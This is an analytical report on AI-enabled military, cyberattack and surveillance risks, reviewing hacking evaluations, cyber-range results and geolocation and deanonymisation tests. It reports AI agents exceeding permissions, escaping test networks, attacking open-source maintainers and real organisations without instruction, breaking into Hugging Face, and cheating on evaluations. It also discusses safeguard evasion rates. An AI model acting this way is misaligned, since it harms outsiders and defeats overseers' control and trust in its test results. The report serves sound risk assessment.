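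Replacing soldiers with machines keeps them out of danger, but it also creates the risk of an army that cannot refuse orders. The race argument partly addresses this risk, since a country with its own drones is harder for a foreign dictator's drones to conquer. It is weaker in the crisis and deterrence scenarios, where each side's faster systems leave the other side's leaders less time to decide. None of these arguments does much to address the threat from small armed groups, except that armies may also build better defences against drones.

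The race is also a weak reason to test less, because a weapon that fails in its first battle gives its owner no lead. Hegseth's memo lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and he said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as operational risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He wants constant experimentation in the field instead, with feedback within days, which may well expose faults sooner than a slow formal review.

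### Harms of failure and harms of success

In his February statement, Amodei argued that today's models are too unreliable to control autonomous weapons. In the essay, he fears that such weapons could work so well that a few people could use them to rule by force. More reliable models would ease the first concern but worsen the second.

When an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the harm comes from the AI failing. The relevant evidence is its error rate, measured in realistic conditions and compared with that of soldiers. An obedient drone army, or a small group that uses AI as its engineer, can cause harm because the AI works well. For these threats, a test that a model fails is reassuring only until a better model appears. Lasting reassurance would have to come from limits outside the model, such as a law that divides command of the drones or a shortage of explosives.

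In the other scenarios, more reliable AI would reduce some harms but leave others in place or make them worse. A more accurate targeting system would kill fewer people by mistake, but it would also help an army kill more of the people it means to kill, including any it has no right to attack. More reliable warning systems would cause fewer false alarms in a crisis, but they would not give leaders more time if both sides used them to act faster. AI that could find every submarine would undermine deterrence, which could lead to war. War could also start if a president wrongly believed that AI had found them all.

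## How AI could make cyberattacks more damaging

Hackers work in stages. They first find a target, such as a company with an outdated server. Then they get in, often with a stolen password or an exploit, which is a program or method that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. They spread from the first machine to others, collecting the permissions they need. Finally, they steal data, lock it until the owner pays, or destroy something. The most prized flaws are zero-days, which are unknown to those who could fix them. Many intruders don't need one, because old flaws remain on machines that nobody has updated.

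*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly harm from one type of attack by multiplying four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. The chance of success is itself calculated by splitting the attack into as many as 14 steps and multiplying the chances of completing each one, so small improvements compound. For example, raising an attacker's chance at each of five steps from 60% to 80% raises the overall chance of success from about 8% to about 33%.

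AI could raise any of the four quantities, and measuring each one requires different evidence. Incident counts give some idea of volume. A success rate also requires a count of failures, which attackers do not publish and victims may never notice. To tell whether attackers are reaching more valuable targets, researchers need to know who the victims were and how well defended they were. Speed also matters, though it is not one of the four, because a faster intruder can make more attempts and may finish before anyone responds.

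### Many more attacks by people with little skill

1. Someone who cannot program downloads a ready-made hacking framework and connects it to a cheap open-weight model.
2. The agent checks thousands of organisations for well-known weaknesses.
3. It gets into the few that have neglected basic security.
4. Its user sells the stolen data or demands a ransom.

To make these attacks more damaging, AI has to increase the number of attempts, but the success rate can stay very low. If one attempt in 1,000 works, going from 1,000 attempts to 100,000 increases the number of victims from one to 100. Most victims would be small firms, councils and charities, which *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls "trailing-edge organizations". Without AI, the same attacker could still buy stolen passwords, but would need more time and skill to use them on many victims.

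This scenario has the most direct support. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. Attack counts are hard to interpret, though, because they also rise when defenders get better at noticing attacks (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). It would be more useful to count the organisations that lost data or money, because if that number stayed flat while attempts multiplied, the extra attacks would be mostly a nuisance.

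### Better attacks by states and skilled criminals

1. An intelligence service or experienced gang chooses a ministry, an arms manufacturer or a large software supplier.
2. Its agents study the target's systems and build tools for them.
3. When security software recognises a tool, an agent replaces it.
4. The intruders stay long enough to take what they came for, or use the supplier's access to reach its customers.

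These attackers already had skilled staff, so extra failed attempts would gain them little. To make their attacks more damaging, AI has to raise their success rate or let them reach better-defended targets. When these attacks succeed, the victims lose military secrets or the personal data of millions of people.

Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, doubts that AI will make cyberattacks more damaging. He distinguishes efficiency (doing more with less) from effectiveness (reliably getting the result the attacker wants). He argues that intruders have to deceive, and that language models are poor at deception because they tend to reproduce patterns from their training data. Generic tools are also easier to detect, so an elite group that automated its work might get caught more often. He cites a Chinese campaign in which Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and failed against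 most of about 30 targets.

That failure rate is hard to judge without knowing how often the same group fails without AI. A spy agency might be satisfied with a few successes in 30. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says AI has "collapsed" the gap in labour and tools between states and lone operators, which is nearly the opposite of Maschmeyer's view. Maschmeyer also wrote in April, and by December the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) described a very different level of ability. A good test would have expert teams attack well-defended networks with and without AI, and compare how many reached their objective undetected.

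### Flaws found and used before defenders can fix them

1. An attacker uses a model to find a zero-day, or to work out how to exploit a flaw that a supplier has just announced.
2. The model produces a working exploit in hours.
3. The attacker uses it against everyone who runs the software.
4. Organisations that have not installed a fix lose data or control of their machines.

In this case, AI has to make attackers faster to increase the damage, and the effect depends on how quickly defenders install fixes. Suppose a clinic takes 30 days to install a fix. If attackers need 20 days to build an exploit, they have 10 days to use it against the clinic. If they need only one day, they have 29 days. For a company that installs fixes in two days, the same change increases exposure from zero to one day. Once attackers need only a day, further speed adds very little, and the clinic's exposure depends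 almost entirely on how quickly it can repair its systems.

Criminals raced to exploit new software flaws long before AI, so AI adds risk by giving them more time to attack before the flaws are fixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that the time available to fix an announced flaw had already shrunk to days in some cases. The NCSC has forecast that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly" increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Suppliers could test this forecast by checking whether most customers had updated before the first attack on each flaw.

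Suppliers are releasing a record number of fixes, which could help attackers as well as defenders. Each fix protects those who install it, but attackers can also use it to work out where unpatched machines are vulnerable.

### Disruption of power, water or hospitals

A criminal can disrupt a hospital by locking its patient records, without knowing anything about medical equipment, and the ransom supplies a motive. Murray and colleagues accordingly group hospitals with banks as "financially attractive" targets. Power and water are different:

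1. A very capable group gets into a utility's office network.
2. It crosses into the separate systems that control pumps, valves or circuit breakers.
3. It learns what each control does and which safety devices would interfere.
4. It cuts the supply or damages equipment in a way that staff cannot quickly reverse.
5. Homes and hospitals go without power or clean water, and people may die if the outage lasts.

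To make cyberattacks more damaging, AI has to help groups get through the second and third steps, where they would otherwise have failed, so that they can reach more valuable targets. Murray and colleagues assign these attacks to the second-highest of five capability levels and exclude hobbyists as unrealistic attackers.

This is the least specific of the five scenarios because it is easy to skip the steps between a break-in and a blackout. Water companies may use different controllers and emergency procedures, so an intruder who understands one plant may not understand another. Disabling a control-room screen may achieve little if staff can work the pumps by hand. The attacker's motive is also unclear. Most criminals want money, and cutting off a city's water would attract far more police attention than locking a sales database. A state might want the option of sabotage in wartime but fear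 retaliation for using it in peacetime.

In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. A one-hour interruption at a small water company and a week-long national blackout would both fit this warning, but they would require very different attackers.

Those who take the danger more seriously reply that agents can supply the missing knowledge. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, where researchers had Claude re-create attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The laboratory estimated that this took three hours instead of several weeks. When one tool failed, Claude found another known method of doing the same job. The researchers used a Claude model from 2025, and newer models are much more capable.

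But the researchers were experts who had built Claude's tools in advance, and their laboratory ran the simulated plant. The result is good evidence that AI saves specialists time, but weaker evidence that an outsider could learn an unfamiliar plant. A better argument for the reply is that intruders can steal the manuals. Anthropic reports that one espionage group, which used Claude throughout its operations, took only days to work out the design of a drone's vision system from stolen files. An agent might do the same with a utility's engineering documents.

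Researchers could test whether AI agents can cause a lasting outage by giving them a simulated plant they had never seen, with staff on duty who could switch to manual control. If the agents reached the control systems but could not cause such an outage, equipment knowledge would still be a barrier. The test would not measure whether anyone wants to carry out an attack.

### An agent that breaks in without orders

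1. A company gives an agent a legitimate task, such as passing a security test.
2. The agent finds the task hard and looks for another way to complete it.
3. It breaks out of the network meant to contain it, or uses a password it was never given permission to use.
4. It enters another organisation's systems and copies, changes or disrupts something there.

When an AI agent attempts a break-in that nobody intended, there is no human attacker for AI to help. The risk depends instead on how often agents exceed their permissions and how far they get. Even a very low rate could matter. If one run in a million led to an attempted break-in and companies started a billion runs a year, there would be 1,000 attempts a year. Almost all of this risk comes from AI, because earlier self-copying programs that escaped their authors' control could use only the methods their authors had written into them.

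Martin reported that during the summer of 2026, models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as exposed passwords. So far the victims have been bystanders to a test, but a more capable agent could do them more harm. Companies could give the strongest evidence against this scenario by publishing how many runs they monitored, how many gave the agent a real chance to break out, and how often the agent took it.

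Unpredictable agents are also a problem for criminals and spies, who cannot be sure that an agent will attack the right organisation or return genuine data.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

One clear advantage for defenders is that a software company can search its own code and repair it before release, and a single repair can protect every customer. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws that organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. Flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed are still a risk, because an attacker with the same tools might find them too.

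People usually argue that attackers have the advantage because they need only one opening, while defenders have to close them all. Suppose a company has 100 flaws that would let someone in and a 99% chance of fixing each. The chance that at least one remains is about 63%. But if an intruder who gets in has to take ten more actions, and the company has a 20% chance of noticing each, the intruder finishes undetected only about 11% of the time. So the argument is strong for companies that watch only for break-ins, but much weaker for those that also monitor activity inside their networks and act quickly on alarms.

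*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested the balance between attack and defence by setting AI agents against each other. Attackers did not get in significantly more often than defenders secured their systems, even when the defenders also had to keep those systems running. This could mean that the sides are evenly matched or that there were too few contests to detect a difference. Such contests also leave out most of the people who must approve a repair in a real organisation.

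Dave Chismon, a senior technology official at the NCSC, argues that an exploit either works or fails, which gives an AI agent a clear signal to learn from. He says defence often has no such signal, and a bad repair can bring down the business it was meant to protect, so someone has to check each defensive action and answer for it. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly concludes that attackers will probably gain more in the near term, because finding flaws and writing exploits are easier to speed up than coordinating repairs across several teams.

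CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) lists the growing cost of running the best models as one reason AI may help attackers more than defenders. A hospital may have to pay to check everything it owns, including machines whose manufacturer no longer issues fixes, while a criminal can spend the same money on the most promising targets. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that a whole country could face attackers with frontier models while high prices or another state's export rules kept those models from its own defenders.

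Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When an OpenAI model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, AI agents helped the company detect the intrusion almost at once. But the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that Claude's safeguards blocked the company's attempts to analyse the intrusion, and it used Chinese open-weight models instead. Loosening those safeguards for everyone would help attackers too, so developers would need a quick way to verify who is defending a network.

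The balance would move towards defenders if suppliers searched their code for flaws before release, installed fixes automatically and replaced equipment that nobody can update. Reliable tests of AI-written repairs would also help, because managers could approve the repairs faster. The balance would move towards attackers if capable open-weight models spread faster than repairs, or if AI coding assistants added flaws faster than defenders removed them.

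*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 effects and finds no single answer, across the whole field, to whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Maschmeyer and the National Academies both expect defenders to benefit in the long run if they adopt AI and speed up repairs, and Maschmeyer accepts that poorly protected organisations will suffer more in the meantime. The two differ mainly over large, well-funded targets, where Maschmeyer thinks AI already helps the defence more. A bank with its own security team and a clinic with one part-time technician could therefore face the same AI-equipped attackers with opposite results.

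## Tests of AI hacking ability

Researchers test how well AI models can hack in three main ways. They give a model isolated puzzles, ask it to find flaws in real software, or have it carry out a whole attack in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built to test attackers or defenders. A model can do well on one kind of test and badly on another. For example, a model that finds flaws quickly could help an attacker strike before suppliers release a fix, but might still fail to find its way through a company's network.

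Many of the public results come from Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, a government body that tests frontier models before and after release.

### Isolated puzzles

In a "capture the flag" puzzle, a model must find a weakness in a small, self-contained system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. AISI sorts its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them, from that of a technically minded novice to that of an expert with at least ten years in security. No model could complete the expert puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

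Models now reach the maximum score on some of these tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have read about some of the older flaws during training, or the recent ones may be harder. Either way, the 39% score is the better guide to how the model would handle a flaw that a supplier has just announced.

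Puzzles also test one skill at a time. A real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across several machines, and an early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

### Flaws in real software

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody had planted a flaw for it to find. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July 2026, solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by how difficult it expected them to be:

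| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty labels did not predict the results well. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Tasks that people expect to be difficult may not be difficult for a model, so the assumption that a model can solve only easy challenges would be a poor basis for deciding which systems are safe. The elite challenges were the exception, since neither model solved any.

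GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during the tests. One was in a widely used database program and let an attacker run commands on the server. Another was in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protective layers, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the machine. Irregular is reporting all the flaws to the suppliers.

These results probably carry over to real attacks better than those from the other two designs. Someone looking for a zero-day can work on their own copy of the software, where no defender is watching and failures use up only time and computing. One success in a hundred attempts can be enough. The attacker still has to reach a victim running the software before the supplier fixes the flaw.

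### "The Last Ones"

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, and AISI built in weaknesses for it to find.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. gentic.news reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished 2 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a later version of Mythos Preview. With only ten runs each, a difference of one success is almost no evidence of which model is better. Even Mythos Preview's rise from three successes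 to six could be partly luck.

Test results also depend on how much computing the testers allow. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run. According to The Decoder, no model solved "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million. If testers had stopped every run at 20 million, they would have reported that no model could solve it.

The later version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 runs. This range includes operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment, so it is relevant to the scenario in which hackers cut off power or water. The version that AISI tested in April failed on this range because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so that test did not show what it could do with the controls. "Cooling Tower" has no staff to notice a problem and take over by hand, so the results leave open whether a model could cause a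 lasting outage.

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and it began building harder test ranges to find out.

### "Zero Energy"

The hardest of the new ranges, "Zero Energy", simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range has much stronger security than "The Last Ones", and AISI did not plant a way in. The task was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

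On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time or computing. A model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still succeed 12 times in a row about once in 20 tries, so these results don't prove that either model always succeeds. But they are a large change from April, when the best model finished a much easier range in fewer than half its runs.

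The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run, which cost about $50. Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly calls this a poor comparison, since building a test and passing it are different tasks.

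Besides trying known techniques, the models formed hypotheses about how the network worked, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI says the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

Several things made the test easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

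- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off.
- The network had automated security software, but no person or AI responded to alarms.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off, because it did not work properly in the simulation.
- The machines lacked the latest fixes, from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

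The setup mistake matters most for interpreting the result. The models started without passwords, but AISI says they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence that they can move through a well-secured network and take control of it, but weaker evidence that they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

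Other differences could have made the range harder to attack than a real company's network. It had no employees for the models to trick and none of the forgotten old machines that most large networks contain. The models also had no internet access and no human to steer them. For this reason, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do.

The public versions have their safeguards on. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests where people try to get around the safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, but the attempts are not independent, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. An attacker also needs the model's help for hours, so one successful request would not get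 them far.

### How fast the ability is growing and spreading

AISI tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI thought the time horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. At the newer rate, the time horizon would grow almost sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold.

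Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump, because its puzzles had become too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a time horizon.

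A separate study by the research firm Lyptus, involving ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The Lyptus and AISI studies found roughly the same rate of improvement, but their estimates of how capable the models are cannot be compared because Lyptus used a 50% success rate and AISI used 80%.

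In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On puzzles, the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, matched closed models from four months earlier. On "The Last Ones", it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading US closed models.

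If the July lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, anyone could download a model of similar ability between about March and June 2027. AISI warns against extrapolating this way, because it does not know whether open-weight developers can repeat the recent jumps. Any safeguards on such a model would hardly matter. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the July tests, refused a few tasks, but this barely slowed the testers.

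Price could matter as much as the lag, at least when people with little skill attack thousands of small organisations. A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The DeepSeek model is weaker, but it may be good enough to attack organisations with very poor security.

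### How much AI helps human hackers

None of these tests measures uplift, because they show only what a model does alone. Human experts took part in some of the studies, but only to show how long the tasks take people. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models in the "Zero Energy" test could help a human attacker.

A proper trial would recruit people of several skill levels, such as students, programmers and professional security testers. Everyone would attack the same harmless target, but only a random half of each group could use AI. Some participants could use last year's model to show how much the new one adds.

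The missing comparison matters because the scenarios in the previous section make different assumptions about who gains most. A working agent could transform what novices can do, since they start with almost no skill. Experts might gain less, or they might gain more by noticing the agent's mistakes and redirecting it. The main result would be more attacks on poorly defended organisations if novices gain most, and greater risk to ministries and large software suppliers if experts do.

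The range results provide some evidence about what novices could do with AI. In the "Zero Energy" test, AISI gave the models only an objective, which a novice could also do. But AISI's staff had set up the agent and given it a suitable machine and a connection to the target, and the safeguards were off. A trial would show how many novices can manage that part themselves. The range results provide very little evidence about experts, because the models worked alone and didn't rely on a user's hacking skill.

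### Agents that attack without instructions

A model that can break into a network may do so without being asked. In September 2026 AISI published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software to reach the people who rely on it. The model's targets included the volunteers who maintain free software, as Gooding describes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

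Simulations let researchers repeat the same situation many times and compare models fairly, without harming anyone. But the results depend on the situation the designers choose. If they build a task that an agent can hardly finish by legitimate means, they will see more break-ins than a company that gives its agents ordinary work. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the rate of break-ins.

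Real incidents avoid that problem, and there have been several. In one of AISI's routine hacking tests, AI agents took what AISI describes as sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and in October published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack. An OpenAI model had earlier broken into Hugging Face, although OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra was not involved.

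These cases show that agents can get out of a test and reach outsiders, but not how often they do. Most come from security tests, where the agent already has hacking tools and an order to attack something. An agent that books travel or checks invoices has neither, and may be much less likely to break into a system.

Unsanctioned behaviour also makes ordinary test scores harder to trust. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. An agent that reads the answer from a badly protected file has not solved the puzzle, so its score overstates the skill the puzzle was meant to measure. However, finding a weakness in the test is itself a different kind of hacking skill. Testers have to read the record of each run to tell which skill the agent used.

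### When the evidence is secret

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that the two companies found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and told the US government about them. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

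The secrecy is reasonable because publishing a weakness in an encryption method could help attackers target everyone who uses it, and replacing the method might take years. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging the claim, because they cannot tell whether the findings would let a spy read somebody's messages or would only slightly improve an attack that remains impractical.

Irregular also withheld the technical details of the flaws GPT-6 Astra found. The suppliers can confirm each flaw and release a fix, and other researchers can then study the flaw. But a widely used encryption method may have no single supplier to confirm a weakness and release a fix.

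Outsiders can still look for indirect evidence. If standards bodies hurriedly withdrew a method, or large software companies replaced it without much explanation, the findings were probably serious. That evidence would be ambiguous, because many organisations are already changing their encryption to prepare for quantum computers. Independent cryptographers could give a better answer if the companies with the findings let them examine the work in confidence and publish a judgment of how serious it is. Those companies could also publish a digital fingerprint of their documents now and the documents themselves later. This would prove that they had not changed their claim since, and show what they knew and when, but not whether they were right to call the danger remote.

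### Alert defenders, penalties and payoffs

None of AISI's ranges has had human defenders. In a real company, somebody may notice an odd login, disconnect a machine or reset every password during the attack. "The Last Ones" also has no penalty for setting off alarms, so a careless attack that eventually works scores as well as a quiet one.

Irregular's results suggest that this could make a real difference. It tested GPT-6 Astra on 22 smaller tasks, and the model succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws. On tasks that required it to avoid detection, it succeeded only 52% of the time, almost the same rate as GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because there were few tasks, but GPT-6 Astra seems much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in and no better at avoiding detection.

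An intruder on a live network also has fewer chances to retry. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine out of ten of Irregular's longer attack scenarios, but its average success rate was 59%. The first figure is more useful for an attacker who can practise in private, but the average is closer to what an attacker faces against a real company, where a failed attempt may alert the victim or lead the police to whoever paid for the account.

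Sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many hacking tests and that its release did not cause a catastrophe, according to Epoch AI's review of the evidence. This is a good reason not to treat test scores as forecasts of damage. It is much weaker evidence that the models lack the abilities the tests show, because GPT-5.5's users may not have wanted to attack anyone, or its safeguards may have stopped them.

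The tests don't measure whether anyone would have a reason to carry out an attack, and they end before an attacker would make any money. Suppose a run costs $168, as it did in the "Zero Energy" test, and one run in 100 succeeds against real companies. Each success would then cost $16,800 in computing on average. A ransomware gang could easily profit if its victims were large firms, but not if they were small charities. The gang would also have to find data worth paying for, negotiate a ransom and collect it without being caught. An intelligence service could easily afford the $16,800, but might call off the operation if 99 failed attempts were likely to reveal who was behind it.

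## Tests of finding people and writing weapons software

Researchers have published far fewer tests of AI's ability to find people or write weapons software than of its ability to hack. Most of the figures come from evaluations that Anthropic released in September 2026, which covered its own Claude models and Chinese open-weight models, mainly Kimi K3. Anthropic has an interest in the results because it competes with the developers of the Chinese models and argues for preserving democracies' lead in AI chips. But in most of the tests, its own models look more dangerous than the Chinese ones.

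### Linking accounts

An investigator watching a Telegram account may want to know whether the same person posts on Instagram under another name. Anthropic tested whether a model could make such links, using 200 tasks built from invented social media posts by members of two fictional protest movements, one in Mexico City and one in Kolkata. The model had to match accounts across four platforms and then sort the people behind them into targets, close associates of targets and bystanders.

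The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's matches that are correct) and recall (the share of true matches that it finds). F1 treats false matches and missed matches as equally bad, but they have very different effects on the people under surveillance. A missed match leaves a protester unidentified, while a false match may send the police to someone uninvolved.

Claude Mythos Preview did best at both jobs. Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when there was less evidence and the characters were more careful. It sorted people into categories about as well as Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.

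An AI model wrote all the posts, and Anthropic admits that they contain repetitive and unnatural phrasing. This phrasing could make the accounts easier to link than real ones if each character repeats its own odd phrases, or harder if all the characters sound alike. Anthropic therefore uses the scores to compare models, not to estimate how well any model would do on real accounts.

### What it costs to read a million files

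The time the work took is probably a better guide to real use than the scores. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which Anthropic estimates would take a person 2.5 hours to read. Mythos Preview produced its full assessment in 11 minutes on average.

Suppose a government holds a file of this length on each of a million people. Human analysts would need 2.5 million hours to read them all, which is a year's work for 1,250 people at 2,000 hours each. The model would need about 183,000 hours, so a thousand copies running at once would finish in about eight days.

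On a single file, the model is only about 14 times as fast as a human reader. Much of its advantage comes from how easily a government can add copies. An agency can rent a thousand copies for a week, but it cannot recruit, vet and train 1,250 analysts for a week's work and then dismiss them.

The comparison understates the model's advantage in one respect, because analysts would need much longer to assess a file than to read it. But analysts would also save time by searching for keywords and skipping most of the text. A large agency could find 1,250 analysts if it wanted to, as the US Army's domestic monitoring during the Vietnam War showed. The model would make more difference to a small state, or to a government that wanted to read files on 50 million people, which would take 62,500 analysts working for a year.

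### Locating photographs and homes

Anthropic also asked models to work out where people were. In one test it showed them 6,000 photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, without location data, search tools or other help. The median error was 37 km for Mythos Preview, 47 km for Mythos 5, 181 km for Opus 5 and about 385 km for both Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker Claude model.

No human took this test. Anthropic instead compared the models with players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess a location from street-level images, using figures that Haas and colleagues published in 2024. The top 0.01% of players had a median error of 151 km. But they saw different pictures, and could turn and move around in the scene. Street View also shows many ordinary stretches of road, while Flickr users may prefer to photograph landmarks, which are easier to recognise. The two best models are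 probably at least as good as expert players, but the fourfold difference in error does not mean that they are four times as good, because the two groups were tested on different images.

Median error is also a poor measure of whether the police could find someone. The share of guesses that land within a kilometre is more useful. Mythos Preview guessed this closely for 24% of the photographs, Opus 5 for 18% and Kimi K3 for 17%. So Kimi K3 was nearly as likely as Opus 5 to find the right neighbourhood, even though its median error was twice as large. An investigator would still need some way to tell which guesses were accurate.

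In another test, models had to find people's homes from their tweets. Anthropic used a public collection of location-tagged tweets from 2010 and kept 1,697 users who posted mostly from one place. The models saw a week of each user's posts, without the tags, and could search the web. Mythos Preview had the lowest median error, at 20 km, followed closely by Mythos 5 and Opus 5. The median error was 26 km for Kimi K3 and 31 km for both Sonnet 5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2. Always guessing New York City, where many of the users lived, gave an error of 727 km.

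An error of 20 km usually identifies the right metropolitan area, which may contain millions of people. But at least one of the six models placed 135 users, or 8%, within a kilometre of home. Anthropic looked at how:

- 95 had mentioned something specific, such as a street, a postcode or a student hall.
- 17 gave themselves away only through dialect, slang, local events, transit lines or sports teams.
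- 23 were mostly lucky guesses, where the model chose the centre of a city and the user happened to live nearby.

Without the lucky guesses, the share falls below 7%. It would be even lower for someone using a single model, and an investigator who got six different answers would not know which to believe.

The collection has been public for years, so the models might have memorized the answers during training. Anthropic checked by giving them only the pseudonyms of 185 users, and none of the models did better than guessing New York for every user. The age of the data is harder to correct for, because people may now reveal more or less about where they live than they did in 2010.

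Anthropic also thinks its precautions held the scores down. It blocked any search that contained a user's exact words, and the models could not build up a file on someone over several rounds. The models still regularly tried to work out who the users were. After one user posted a tribute to a grandmother that included her surname, two models searched for family records. Their guesses were in roughly the right part of the country but about 90 km from the user's home.

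### Matching pseudonyms to names

Deanonymisation means working out the real identity behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, using posts by real people. In their main experiment, they took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

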